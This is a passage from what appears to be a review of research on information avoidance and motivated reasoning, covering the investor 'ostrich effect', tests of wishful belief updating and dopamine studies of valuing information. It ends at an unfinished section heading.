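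Some of the 40% may not have been avoiding anything. A participant in a hurry might take the larger sum without thinking about the button, even though she would have shared if the payments had been on the screen. Her behaviour would raise the rate of avoidance and lower the rate of altruism, just as wilful ignorance would. Other participants may care mostly about what the experimenter thinks of them. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, ran the experiment double-blind to address that possibility. They also controlled for other explanations, and confirmed the original findings.

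In another experiment by Dana and colleagues, two people know how their choices will affect the same stranger, who loses out only if both choose selfishly. According to Marginal Revolution, each of them is much more likely to choose selfishly in this setup. Ignorance therefore seems to be one of several excuses for acting selfishly. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* argues that people hold on to a biased belief more easily when their peers share it, so excuses may also be easier to keep up in a group.

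The button experiments show that people will pass up free information that would change their decisions. They are weaker evidence that people drop thoughts because the thoughts are unpleasant. A participant who does not click makes a dollar more in half of the cases, and she could have decided not to click by working this out, without learning anything from past rewards.

### Investors who stop checking

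People can check an online investment account every day, for free and in a few seconds, and the company records each visit. In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) used such records to test whether investors look less often when they have reason to expect bad news, a pattern known by the same name as the paper.

In their model, an investor hears how the market has done and then decides whether to check her own account now or wait until the figures reach her anyway. Checking makes the news affect her more strongly, which they call the impact effect. She also gets used to the news sooner and so measures later results against her new level of wealth instead of her old one, which they call updating her reference point. Her own shares may have done better or worse than the market, and checking changes both when she finds out and how much the risk bothers her.

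For an investor with a straight-line u, the surprise makes no difference on average. Let m be the market news in per cent, k the extra impact of looking, and θ the share of the news that she still has to get used to later if she does not look. Looking feels like (1 + k)m now and nothing later. Not looking feels like m now and θm later. The gain from looking is therefore

(k − θ) · m.

If the market has fallen by 4%, k is 0.5 and θ is 0.2, an investor who looks feels −6 tonight and nothing more later. If she doesn't look, she feels −4 tonight and −0.8 later, a total of −4.8, so she doesn't look. After a rise of 4% the signs change and she looks. But if θ were 0.8, because news she has avoided still affects her almost in full when it arrives, not looking would total −7.2. She would then look after bad news and put off looking after good news. The ostrich effect thus depends on whether looking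 adds more pain now than it spares her later. With a concave u, the possible surprise is a further reason not to look. In a flat market it is the only consideration, so the model predicts that she won't look then either.

Karlsson and colleagues had daily totals of account checks from two institutions. In Sweden, citizens choose how to invest part of their state pension. Between January 2002 and October 2004, about 9,800 of them a day looked at their accounts without changing anything. When the stock index was 1% higher relative to its average over the previous four days, 120 to 140 more people looked, an increase of just over 1%. At Vanguard, an American investment company, log-ins averaged about 417,000 a day between January 2006 and June 2008, and there were 18,000 to 23,000 more when the index was higher by the same amount.

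More newspaper coverage of shares when prices are rising could explain why investors log in more then, but Karlsson and colleagues knew of no evidence for this. They add that if it were true, one would have to ask why readers want more coverage in good times. Investors also don't seem to log in more at these times mainly because they are trading more. In the Swedish records, the number of people who only looked had a correlation of 0.35 with the index when the number of trades was held fixed. The number of trades had a correlation of only 0.04 when looking was held fixed.

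Daily login totals cannot show which investors stayed away, but Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Financial Attention*, followed individual retirement accounts at Vanguard through 2007 and 2008. They randomly selected 100,000 accounts, from about 1.2 million, whose owners received no statements by post, so logging in was these owners' main way of finding out how their investments were doing. Only 2.7% never logged in during the two years, and half logged in on 36 days or more. Half traded on no more than one day, so most logins had no immediate practical result.

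Log-ins were 9.5% lower the day after the Dow Jones index fell. The drop was still about 8% when Sicherman and colleagues controlled for front-page news about the market, expected volatility, and returns over the previous week and month. Each additional front-page article was associated with about 4% more log-ins, but press coverage did not explain the ostrich effect.

People who owned only bonds did the reverse and logged in more when shares fell. This is hard to explain if investors are just busier or gloomier on bad days. Bondholders enjoy checking their savings when shareholders have lost money, though they might also have logged in because they were considering buying shares at lower prices.

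But log-ins rose after very large falls, most of all in the crisis of late 2008, when investors had little reason to hope for good news. In an earlier, smaller study, Gherzi and colleagues found more attention after large movements in either direction. They called this the meerkat effect and rejected the ostrich effect because of it. Sicherman and colleagues think both effects occur. They estimate that a fall reduced log-ins unless it was worse than about 3% in a day, which was rare. After a large enough fall, people may log in because they need to know whether they can still retire, or just because they are curious.

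### Looking again at a known price

An investor who knows that the market fell does not know exactly how her own shares did. If she doesn't check her account, she may be avoiding news, or she may be avoiding the sight of something she has more or less worked out already. These records don't distinguish between the two. To separate them, a researcher needs people who already have the information and can choose whether to look at it again.

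Sicherman and colleagues tested this using weekend logins. Prices do not change between Saturday and Sunday, so someone who logs in on both days learns nothing new on Sunday. Over 92 weekends, the number of people who logged in on both days was about 3% higher for each additional 1% that the market had gained on Friday. However, more people may have logged in on Saturday after the market rose on Friday. In that case, more would have logged in on both days even if the good news had no effect on whether they logged in again on Sunday.

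In *Attention Utility*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by starting with people who had already logged in once. They used records of 97,385 accounts at Barclays Stockbroking, a British online broker, from April 2012 to March 2016. The customers were mostly men, with an average age of 54, and held five stocks on average. Because the researchers could see every holding, they could calculate the gain or loss on each customer's own shares instead of relying on an index.

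In the five trading days after buying a stock, customers who made no other trade had a 44.5% chance of logging in on a given day if the stock had lost value or stood still the day before, and a chance 3.7 percentage points higher if it had gained. Part of this difference reflected the market and the customers' other shares. Adjusting for those and for the customers' circumstances reduced it to 1.5 points, and comparing each customer only with themselves reduced it to 1.0. The chance of logging in also jumped at the point where a small loss became a small gain. Customers who wanted to find out how the stock had done should have logged in equally often in both cases, because before looking they would not have known whether it had gained or lost.

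That argument assumes that customers knew the price before they logged in, but many may have known it only vaguely. Someone who has heard that his shares are up may log in to see by how much. This is much less likely when the market is closed. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues looked at customers who had logged in on the first day of a weekend or holiday and measured how many logged in again the next day, excluding anyone who traded when the market reopened. These customers had already seen the price, and it had not moved since. Those whose latest purchase had gained on the last trading day were 1.04 percentage points more likely to return than those whose purchase had lost, a relative difference of 4.9%.

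The difference is small. In the Barclays records, each additional 1% of gain went with about half a point fewer return visits, which fits badly with the explanation that people return because a gain is pleasant to look at. Perhaps people remember a large gain well enough to enjoy it without the website. Larger losses did keep more people away.

Models in which people care about news cannot easily explain the return visits. A second look at the same price leaves the customer's belief b unchanged, so he gets the same u(b), the reward for holding that belief, whether or not he looks. That reward therefore gives him no reason to look or to avoid looking. The pleasure or pain must come from looking itself, so it belongs in r(b, a), the ordinary reward for an action. This is attention utility, a reward for attending that people can learn from even when their beliefs stay the same, as the learning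 account requires.

### Paying investors to think about their shares

Logging in is a physical act, and people may have reasons for it that the records don't show. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues therefore ran three online experiments in which people had to decide whether to spend a few minutes thinking about a stock. They recruited private investors who had owned at least one stock for six months or more and asked each of them to name the largest such holding. They then emailed each investor a description, in words and a graph, of how the stock had done over the past six months. The email offered a small payment for completing a survey about the stock and the person's investments in general.

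The first experiment offered investors 1 pound to complete the survey. The completion rate was 25.7% among investors whose stock had fallen and about 5 percentage points higher among those whose stock had gained. This was a relative increase of 20.8% according to the paper's introduction, or 19.7% according to its results section. The second experiment repeated this but offered a random half of the investors 2 pounds. In the third, with American investors, a random half received a graph without the percentages and read that they would get the exact figures if they took the survey.

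| Experiment | Investors | Effect of a gain | Effect of beating the stock index | Effect of the other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Britain | 1,753 | +5.1 points | +5.9 points | none made |
| 2, Britain | 3,274 | +4.6 points | +4.3 points | double pay: +2.9 points |
| 3, United States | 3,945 | +1.4 points (may be chance) | +7.4 points | offer of exact figures: −1.0 point (may be chance) |

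This is the closest evidence from people that attention itself is rewarded, and the measured behaviour most like the translator leaving the letter in the drawer. An investor who ignored the email gave up a pound to avoid a few minutes of thinking about her stock. She already knew how it had done, so she was not avoiding news or gaining from strategic ignorance, and answering could not affect the stock. The survey took the same time and paid the same whether her stock had gained or lost, so the ordinary effort of paying attention cannot easily explain the difference between the two cases either, though explaining a bad purchase might be harder work than explaining a good one.

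The experiments do not rule out every other explanation. Investors chose their own stocks, so the researchers could not randomly assign gains and losses. People who pick winning stocks may also be more likely to answer surveys. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues consider this unlikely, because a stock's performance over six months depends so much on luck. They also note that people who felt poorer after a loss should have been keener to earn the pound. Bad mood is harder to rule out, because an email about a loss might put someone off surveys on any subject. Inviting some of the investors to a survey on another subject would have settled this, but the researchers did not do so in any of the three experiments.

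Doubling the pay by adding a pound had an effect of 2.9 points, compared with 4.6 points for the difference between a gain and a loss. That gap is well within the margin of error, and the effect of the extra pound was so uncertain that it could have been zero. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tentatively conclude that investors would give up more than another pound to avoid thinking about a losing stock, but it is safer to conclude that both effects were small and roughly the same size.

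The offer of exact figures made no detectable difference, which suggests that people did not take the survey out of curiosity about the stock. But the offer was not very tempting, because everyone could still see from the graph whether the line went up or down, and anyone who wanted the percentage could have looked up the price online in less time than the survey took.

The American results are also less clear than the British ones. A gain alone made little difference to the response rate, but beating the index raised it by about a third. In the first British experiment, the two measures had almost always agreed, so the researchers could not have told which one mattered. American investors may have taken less pleasure in a gain if the rest of the market had gained more. If so, whether a fact is pleasant to think about depends on what a person compares it with, and a researcher who guesses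 the wrong comparison will miss the effect.

None of the experiments shows how the preference arose. An investor may have learned from repeated experience that thinking about a falling stock feels bad, or she may have read the email and predicted that the survey would be unpleasant. Distinguishing these explanations would require following the same people over time to see whether each unpleasant log-in made the next one less likely, with the size of the loss held fixed. Four years of daily log-in data from Barclays might allow such a test.

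### Who looks away, and what it costs them

The Barclays records show the effect mainly in men. A gain on the latest purchase raised a man's chance of logging in by 1.4 percentage points and a woman's by about 0.6. Sicherman and colleagues had found the same difference at Vanguard, where older investors and those with larger balances also reacted more strongly to falls. At Barclays, the size of the portfolio made no difference, but customers who held many stocks responded less to any one of them, perhaps because they usually had another stock worth looking at.

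Avoidance seems to be partly a lasting trait, since investors who avoided checking their portfolios when markets fell in 2007 tended to do so again in 2008. A learned habit could explain this, but an inborn sensitivity to bad news could explain it equally well.

Customers have to log in before they can trade, so looking away from one stock can affect decisions about the others. At Barclays, customers were about half a percentage point more likely to trade another stock on days when their latest purchase was showing a gain, an increase of roughly 10% over the usual rate. Among customers who logged in, the gain made almost no further difference to whether they traded another stock. So people who stayed away because of one bad purchase also left their other shares alone. The translator does something similar if she stops going through her post because one envelope is from the tax office.

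It is less clear whether not looking harms investors. Private investors often sell after prices fall and fail to buy back before they recover. Sicherman and colleagues suggest that not looking may protect investors from such mistakes, and at Vanguard the ostriches traded less in falling markets. Someone who knows she panics could even avoid looking on purpose. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues quote the investment writer Rick Ferri, who left his fund company's statements unopened for about three years because his emotions had led him into bad decisions before.

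Self-control of this kind could produce some of the ostrich effect, since investors are most tempted to sell when the market falls, but it explains the weekend visits poorly. The market is closed on Sunday, and an investor worried about panic selling would have had more reason to stay away on Saturday, before she had seen her losses, than on Sunday. Ferri also left every statement unopened, including those with good news, whereas most of the Barclays customers came back to look at their gains.

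## How wishes affect the weighing of evidence, and how to test for it

The translator has opened the letter and read that she owes 2,400 pounds, so she can no longer avoid the news in it. If her wish to owe nothing still affects what she believes, it must do so through how she reasons about that news.

### Building a case

On Kunda's account, she needs a case that would satisfy a neutral observer, and looking for one involves many small choices about attention.

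Wishes can affect what people remember. Kunda describes experiments in which she and two colleagues led some students to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable, then asked them to recall their own past behaviour. Students who had come to value introversion recalled more episodes of introverted behaviour, and recalled them sooner. Their memories also limited what they could believe about themselves. Extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had been led to value. Similarly, the translator may think of the friend who received a demand in error before she thinks of her own year of large invoices, but she cannot forget the invoices.

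She can also look for flaws in the letter. In another of Kunda's experiments, people read a detailed report of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. In one version, the study found that caffeine sped up the disease, and in the other, that caffeine slowed it. Heavy coffee drinkers who read the first version and light coffee drinkers who read the second were less convinced than the rest. They listed fewer strengths in the study and rated its methods as less sound. Yet they agreed with everyone else about which parts of the method were stronger, so they had evidently read the report carefully.

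Then she has to decide when to stop checking. Some psychologists think wishes mainly affect this decision, because people accept welcome news quickly but go on examining unwelcome news until they find something wrong with it. Suppose the bill is correct, but each time the translator checks it, she has a 10% chance of finding what looks like a mistake in her favour. If she is willing to check five times, her chance of finding at least one rises to 41%. She may judge every check fairly and still reach the wrong conclusion, unless she remembers how many checks turned up nothing.

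People seem to find it harder to reach the conclusion they want when they have little information to work with. Kunda reports that people who expect to go on a date with someone usually rate that person as more likable. In one study, white men who expected to date a white woman did not show this effect, perhaps because they knew little about her except her tastes in things like food and colours.

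The evidence is divided on whether people who are good at reasoning do more motivated reasoning, as they might if it depends on building a case. *Bayesian or biased?*, a study of political beliefs, found little sign that analytic thinkers were more biased than others. Their beliefs after new evidence were closer to those of an unbiased reasoner. People who are good at finding excuses may also be better at recognizing poor ones.

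### Good news and bad news

Nobody can say exactly how much weight the translator should give to a misdated invoice, so it is hard to show that she gives it too much. Economists have therefore run tests using news of known reliability. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she owes tax, and consults an online calculator that is right two times out of three. By Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, a verdict of "no debt" should halve the odds of a debt, lowering her belief to 33%, and a verdict of "debt" should double them, raising it to 67%. If her belief falls to 33% after good news but rises only to 60% after bad news, she has multiplied the odds by only 1.5 instead of 2 in response to the bad news. Researchers call this asymmetric updating.

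The comparison has to use odds, because percentages can mislead. If she had started at 30%, correct updating would take her down 12 points to 18% on good news, or up 16 points to 46% on bad news. She might then look like a pessimist although she had made no mistake.

Results from such experiments conflict. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, lists three studies in which people responded more to good news than to bad: Eil and Rao (2011), Charness and Dave (2017), and Möbius and colleagues (2022). He lists five that found no such pattern, among them Ertac (2011), Coutts (2018) and Barron (2020). A small difference between responses to good and bad news can be hard to detect, partly because people in these experiments usually respond too little to both.

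*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) reviews several later experiments that looked for conditions under which the asymmetry appears. Drobner found optimistic updating when participants did not expect to learn the truth soon, and none when they did. This makes sense if people gain little from a comforting belief that will be corrected within minutes. Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking about losses but not about gains, and more of it when the evidence was ambiguous. But Hu and Papadokonstantaki, who studied beliefs that bear on people's self-image, found the asymmetry strongest when participants knew exactly how accurate the news was, and absent when its accuracy was ambiguous. Ambiguity should make it easier for people to justify the conclusion they want, so this last result is hard to explain on Kunda's account.

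Some critics think that the asymmetry is a statistical artefact of the experimental designs. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, treat this dispute as open. They also describe a view on which people can choose which information to look at and how hard to examine it, but their wishes do not influence how they update their beliefs on what they find. This view is very close to the strict hypothesis that reward determines which evidence people take in, and it predicts that wishes will have little effect in simple tests with a single clear signal.

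Wishes might also affect what people later remember of the news. Thaler thinks that the evidence for motivated memory is more consistent than the evidence for asymmetric updating, and cites a 2020 study by Zimmermann, among others. If he is right, an experimenter who asks for beliefs straight after the news will miss much of the effect. Hutmacher and colleagues are more doubtful, citing a meta-analysis in which people remembered congenial information better, but the average effect was small and varied a great deal between studies. The two assessments may differ because Zimmermann's study concerned beliefs about oneself, while the meta-analysis concerned attitudes.

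A person may also have good reason to remember an unwelcome fact, since she cannot prepare an answer to an objection she has forgotten. The translator may know the wording of the demand by heart because she has spent a week arguing with it. The same wish could therefore cause either poor or unusually good recall of bad news, which makes memory tests hard to interpret. Paying people for accuracy can help. Hutmacher and colleagues cite Zimmermann's study, among others, as evidence that incentives for accuracy reduce motivated reasoning.

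### The same beliefs without a wish

The critics who explained motivated reasoning by prior beliefs had a point, because people tend to want their existing beliefs to be true. A voter who supports a policy usually also expects it to work, so when she dismisses a study's evidence that it failed, she may be protecting her hopes or relying on what she has learned so far.

People can also distrust a source for reasons unrelated to their wishes. Suppose two people read "you owe tax" on a website. Both think the site is equally likely to be always right or to answer at random. Before reading it, one had good reason to think there was a 90% chance that they owed tax, and the other had equally good reason to think the chance was 10%. By Bayes' rule, the first should now be 64% sure that the site is reliable, and the second only 17% sure. This looks like motivated reasoning, even though neither person's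 wishes affected their answer. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, explains that this kind of reasoning can produce confirmation bias, in which people give more weight to evidence that agrees with what they already believe.

The objection goes further than this. Suppose the translator does reason from a wish, in the following way. She multiplies her prior probability for each possibility s by how well that possibility explains the evidence o, as Bayes' rule requires, and then by a factor m(s) that is larger for possibilities she likes:

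belief in s after o ∝ p(s) · p(o | s) · m(s).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula does not show whether m(s) belongs with the evidence or with the prior. Suppose her prior for a debt is 30%, and her wish halves the odds. If the letter is 20 times more likely to arrive when she owes money than when she doesn't, she ends up at 81%, while someone with the same prior and no wish would reach 90%. But someone with no wish who started at 18% would also reach 81%, and would agree with her after any other letter too.

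*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* states this result for a general model of people who want both accuracy and a particular conclusion. Each person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person without wishes who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. Researchers therefore cannot detect motivated reasoning by comparing how Democrats and Republicans respond to the same report, or even to a series of reports. But showing that a Bayesian could have produced the same data is not evidence against motivated reasoning, because that is true whether or not wishes affected people's beliefs.

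Asking people for their prior beliefs does not fully solve the problem. If the translator's wish had already influenced her estimate before the letter came, she would have said 18% and then updated perfectly from there. Comparing how people update on good and bad news can detect a wish only if it biases each new update. The experiments that found no asymmetry therefore do not show that their participants' beliefs were free of wishful thinking.

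### Separating wishes from expectations

One way to separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs is to assign the wishes at random. In a study that Kunda describes, participants who expected to play a history quiz watched a man answer every sample question correctly. The experimenters told some that he would be their partner and others that he would be their opponent. Participants who expected to play with him rated him better at history than did those who expected to play against him, who thought that luck played a larger part in the game and that the average student would do better at it. Because the roles were assigned at random, differences in prior beliefs cannot explain the result. But even those who expected to play against him rated him above average, as his perfect score required.

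An earlier study by Kunda partly separated the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs, though without random assignment. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than other women by an article saying that caffeine endangered women's health. Among men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine, coffee drinking made no such difference. The women differed only when the article described the danger as serious.

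Thaler used messages from which an unbiased person could learn nothing about whether the source was truthful. Participants estimated quantities such as the American murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, giving a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the true answer was above or below their number. It came from either a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and participants judged how likely it was to have come from the truthful one. Someone who thinks "above" and "below" equally likely has no reason to trust either message more, since her number already reflects whatever she knew about crime.

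Across 7,902 judgements, the 897 American participants nevertheless rated messages that favoured their political party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it. The gap was larger among strong partisans and appeared on eight of nine political topics. Ratings for messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Participants also trusted false messages on political topics 6 points more than true ones, probably because past wishful thinking had already moved their guesses away from the truth in the direction they liked. A repeat a year later with new participants confirmed the main findings.

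The design works only if people report the middle of their beliefs correctly. A person whose wishes did not affect her reasoning, and who thought the two sources equally common, would show the same 9-point gap if she said her party's side had a 50% chance of being right but privately believed it had a 54.5% chance. Such misreporting could explain the results if participants' first guesses were slightly less favourable to their party than their real beliefs. This might have happened if they answered in a hurry and reached a more partisan view on reflection. Thaler found no sign that they reflected for longer on welcome messages. They spent 14.6 seconds on the page when the message was favourable and 14.8 when it was unfavourable. But they may have thought about different things in that time. A Republican who reads that the murder rate was higher than he guessed may remember crimes, and if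 the message says it was lower, he may remember errors in official statistics.

Participants may also have wanted to make a political statement. Thaler therefore let half of them revise their guesses. They shifted their guesses more often towards their party's side, to the extent that they had trusted the message. This suggests that they meant what they said about the sources.

Another approach varies the order in which people see information. A person who only combines evidence by Bayes' rule should reach the same belief whether she reads A before B or B before A. Little and Nunnari (2025) use this principle in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, randomly varying which party's endorsement of a real ballot proposal people see and when they see it. An endorsement may tell people something about the proposal, but it should count equally whenever they see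 it. If seeing it early changes how they treat later information, it may have given them something to hope for. Forgetting could also produce order effects, so the comparison between parties is important.

Hutmacher and colleagues describe a study by Celniker and Ditto that measured wishes and expectations separately. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of an invented study of the policy. Some judged the methods without seeing the study's results. Both expectations and wishes contributed to biased judgements. But the two may not be separate, because some participants could have said the policy worked because they wanted it to, or supported it because they thought it worked.

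### Two explanations for one coloured ball

Qiao used money to make participants wish for one outcome in a task where the same evidence could be good or bad news. A computer picked one of two carts and one of two urns, X or Y, and drew a ball. Participants saw only the ball's colour and estimated the chance that it came from Urn X. The mix of balls in each urn depended on the cart, so each cart offered a different explanation of the colour. In one part, participants earned the same whichever urn the computer had picked. In the other, they earned more if it was X, which gave them a reason to hope for X but no information about the ball. Everyone did both parts, in random order, so Qiao could compare each person's answers with and without the wish.

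Suppose, for illustration, that purple balls make up 80% of Urn X and 20% of Urn Y in Cart A, and 30% of Urn X and 80% of Urn Y in Cart B. Someone draws a purple ball. If it came from Cart A, there is an 80% chance that the urn was X, and if it came from Cart B, a 27% chance. A Bayesian weighs both possibilities and arrives at 52%. Other people consider only the cart that better explains a purple ball, which is B by a small margin, and answer 27%.

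If a wish makes X count for a quarter more than it should, the Bayesian's belief in X rises from 52% to 58%. For the person who chooses a single explanation, Cart A now seems to fit slightly better than Cart B, so she switches to Cart A and her belief in X jumps from 27% to 83%.

Qiao's participants differed in roughly this way. The extra payment raised the reported chance of X by 1.7 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.4 points among the roughly 17% who usually picked the best-fitting explanation, but only 0.5 points among the more than 60% who weighed both. Qiao also expected the wish to have more effect when the two explanations fitted almost equally well. The estimated effect was larger in those cases, but the difference could have been due to chance.

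A weak average effect can thus hide a strong effect in a minority, which may be one reason why earlier studies disagree. The result also gives some support to an account based on attention, because the money mainly biased participants who dropped one of the two explanations and hardly affected those who kept both in mind. But Qiao did not assign people to these ways of thinking, and people who settle on one explanation may differ in some other way that makes them more prone to wishful thinking.

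### Belief as an unconscious decision

Rigoli thinks that wishes influence belief after the mind has weighed the evidence. In his model, the mind first unconsciously works out the probability of each possibility by Bayes' rule. It then chooses a belief as if placing a bet, considering the value of holding each belief if it is true and if it is false. The person is conscious only of the chosen belief. In one of his examples, someone unconsciously gives dangerous climate change a probability of 20%. Believing in it is worth 10 to her if it is real and 2 if it is not, so the average value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If rejecting it is worth only 2 on average, she will believe in it, and her confidence is the difference of 1.6.

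This model predicts that people's judgements depend on which error would do more harm, but it does not predict wishful thinking in general. The translator would be better off without a debt, but that is true whatever she believes, so the benefit adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out. Rigoli cites an experiment on unequal harms in which people estimated how likely a child was to pick a poisonous apple in an orchard. They gave higher estimates when the child's father could respond to their judgement by putting up a fence than when nothing could stop the child. Underestimating the danger was harmful only when the father could build a fence. But the participants may have given the answer that would get the fence built, in which case the experiment measured what they said rather than what they believed.

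Rigoli considers it an advantage that the model predicts no general optimism, because the evidence for optimism is mixed. But the prediction depends on leaving out belief-based utility, the value a person gets from holding a belief whether or not it is true. If the translator is comforted by believing that she owes nothing, even when she does owe something, that comfort comes only with that belief and no longer cancels. Rigoli himself adds this kind of utility to explain confirmation bias, as a bonus for keeping the belief one already has. To explain why some people grow more convinced after hearing the opposite view, he subtracts value for agreeing with a source they dislike. The model can therefore fit many results, so an experimenter has to measure the values independently to test it.

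### Beliefs that are costly to change

Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, put the wish into the update itself. A person with prior beliefs p who sees evidence o adopts the new beliefs q that give the highest total of

U(q) + α · E_q[log p(o | s)] − λ · KL(q ‖ p).

U(q) is how good it feels to hold the beliefs q. The middle term measures how well those beliefs explain the evidence, and α is how much the person cares about explaining it well. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new beliefs q are from the old beliefs p. λ sets the penalty for moving away from the old beliefs, which may include mental effort. The basic model of optimal expectations has no such penalty.

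If the pleasure of a belief rises in proportion to the probability given to a welcome possibility, the best beliefs are

q(s) ∝ p(s) · p(o | s)^(α/λ) · e^(v(s)/λ),

where v(s) is how pleasant it is to believe in s. With α and λ both equal to 1 and no wish, this is Bayes' rule. With a wish, it is the earlier formula in which m(s) could have belonged to the prior. Suppose v makes the translator halve the odds of a debt. She starts at 30% and reaches 81% after the letter instead of 90%. If λ doubles, changing her mind costs more and she reaches only 58%. The higher cost weakens the pull of her wish, but it weakens the letter's influence too.

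In Hyland and Albarracin's simulations, two agents with the same prior beliefs and evidence but opposite wishes ended up with very different beliefs when α or λ was low. Their beliefs were closer when either was higher. The simulations show what the model implies, but Hyland and Albarracin have not yet tested the model on people.

### How an account based on attention differs

If the translator's wish works only through attention, the amount of bias should depend on how much evidence she can select from. She should be able to convince herself that she doesn't owe a debt when she has to calculate it from a folder of receipts, but not when a single line states the total. In Hyland and Albarracin's model, the wish halves the odds in both cases. The wish would lower her belief from 30% to 18% even if she received a blank sheet of paper.

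Rigoli's model differs most clearly from an attention-based account when the stakes change. Suppose a letter from the tax office mistakenly says that the translator owes money, and the letter contains signs of the mistake. She then learns that the penalty for late payment has tripled. Disbelieving a real debt would now cost her more, so on Rigoli's model she should become more convinced that she owes the money. If the higher penalty instead makes her read more carefully, she should notice the signs and become less convinced.

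One older result counts against attention as the whole explanation. Kunda describes a study in which people watched a discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them and liked them more, but the extra attention did not account for the extra liking. Attention could still explain the liking if what people attended to mattered more than how much attention they paid, which the study's measures would not have settled.

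The timing of a wish could provide a better test. If wishes work by directing attention, they should have the most effect when people form them before seeing the evidence. A wish formed afterwards could still affect what people recall, but not what they took in. If wishes act at Rigoli's decision stage instead, a late one could have as much effect as an early one. Kunda reports a similar comparison for the desire to be accurate. People who learned that they would have to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions if they learned this before reading the material, but not if they learned it after reading and before giving their judgements.

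## How the brain values information

If reward teaches people which facts to look at, the brain must treat the chance to learn something as good or bad, much as it treats the chance of food or money. Neuroscientists have looked for signs of this mainly in the dopamine system. Certain neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical that many researchers think carries the reward prediction error. These neurons fire in a burst when an outcome is better than expected, respond little when it is as expected, and briefly go quiet when it is worse.

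### Monkeys that want to know early

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) trained two monkeys to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one of them. A few seconds later, the monkey got a large or a small drink of water, with equal chances whichever target it had chosen. After the monkey chose one colour, a shape appeared that showed which drink was coming, while the other colour was followed by a shape chosen at random. Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other monkey was choosing it almost always.

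The monkeys might have used the warning to prepare to drink, for example by tensing their cheeks. So in a second task, an informative shape always appeared well before the water, and the monkeys chose only whether to see one immediately or after a delay. They still preferred to see it immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one.

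During the first task, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded from 47 neurons that they identified as dopamine neurons by their electrical behaviour. The neurons fired more at a shape signalling a large drink than at one signalling a small drink. They also fired more when the informative target appeared than when only the random one was available, although both led to the same amount of water on average. This preference for the informative target was larger in the monkey that chose information more strongly. In the other monkey, it was larger in the sessions when that monkey chose information most often. The neurons' response to water had no such relation to the monkeys' choices.

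The disappointment of seeing the small-drink shape should cancel out the pleasure of seeing the other, so it is not obvious why the monkeys would value the information. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka leave two explanations open: good news may count for more than equally bad news, or the monkeys may dislike being uncertain. The monkeys also never received truly bad news, because they always got some water.

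### More information than expected

These findings led to the idea of an information prediction error, the difference between the information received and the information expected. Brydevall, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking*, measured it in people playing a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing. Before hearing the result, a player could pay to see five informative cards turned over one at a time. Mostly black cards meant a win, and mostly red cards a loss. The two errors after each card were

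reward prediction error = 20 × (chance of winning after the card − chance before it)

information prediction error = I − I_expected.

I is how much the card reduces the player's uncertainty. Uncertainty is 1 bit when a win and a loss are equally likely, and 0 when she is sure of the result.

Suppose the first card is red, which lowers her chance of winning from 50% to 31%. If the second card is also red, her chance falls to 12.5% and her expected winnings drop by 3.75 cents, so the reward prediction error is negative. But her uncertainty falls by 0.35 bits, more than the 0.12 bits she could have expected, so the information prediction error is positive. If the second card is black, both signs reverse, because her chance returns to 50%, which leaves her better off but as uncertain as she was at the start.

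Brydevall and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 23 people playing a card game. A brain wave that is more negative after disappointing rewards was also more negative after cards that gave less information than expected. However, a smaller difference of the same kind appeared when players watched cards they knew meant nothing. A card usually gives more information than expected if it matches the earlier cards, so part of the effect may be a response to matching colours.

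### Paying to know and paying not to know

Charpentier, Bromberg-Martin and Sharot tested whether people want bad news as much as good, as they would if they valued information only for reducing uncertainty. In the experiment, described in ScienceDaily's *How your brain decides between knowledge and ignorance* (2018), 62 participants saw a series of lotteries, some with a high chance of winning and some with a high chance of losing, and said whether they wanted to know each result. The computer played every lottery either way, and participants received the total at the end, so knowing a result could not change it. Participants chose to know more often when the odds were good than when they were bad.

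In a simulated stock market, participants were more likely to pay to see the value of their shares when the market was rising, and more likely to pay not to see it when the market was falling. On the whole, they still wanted the information in a falling market, and they would pay more for it after large movements in either direction. Expecting bad news therefore made them less curious, but only sometimes made them avoid the information.

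The researchers scanned the brains of 36 participants. They looked at the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, and the nucleus accumbens, to which many of those neurons connect. When participants were about to learn the result of a good lottery, but not a bad one, activity in these regions resembled the response to rewards such as money. This signal predicted how much participants preferred to know, and it was separate from the response when they found out whether they had won. But the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, responded more to the prospect of knowledge than of ignorance whether the odds were good or bad.

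The first signal is close to what the learning hypothesis requires, because it gives finding out a different value depending on the likely news. The second suggests a more general wish to know, which would work against avoidance. If the translator's brain produces both, she may leave the letter shut and still partly want to open it. But a scanner measures blood oxygen, not dopamine, and cannot show that either signal caused anyone's choice.

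### Raising dopamine with a drug

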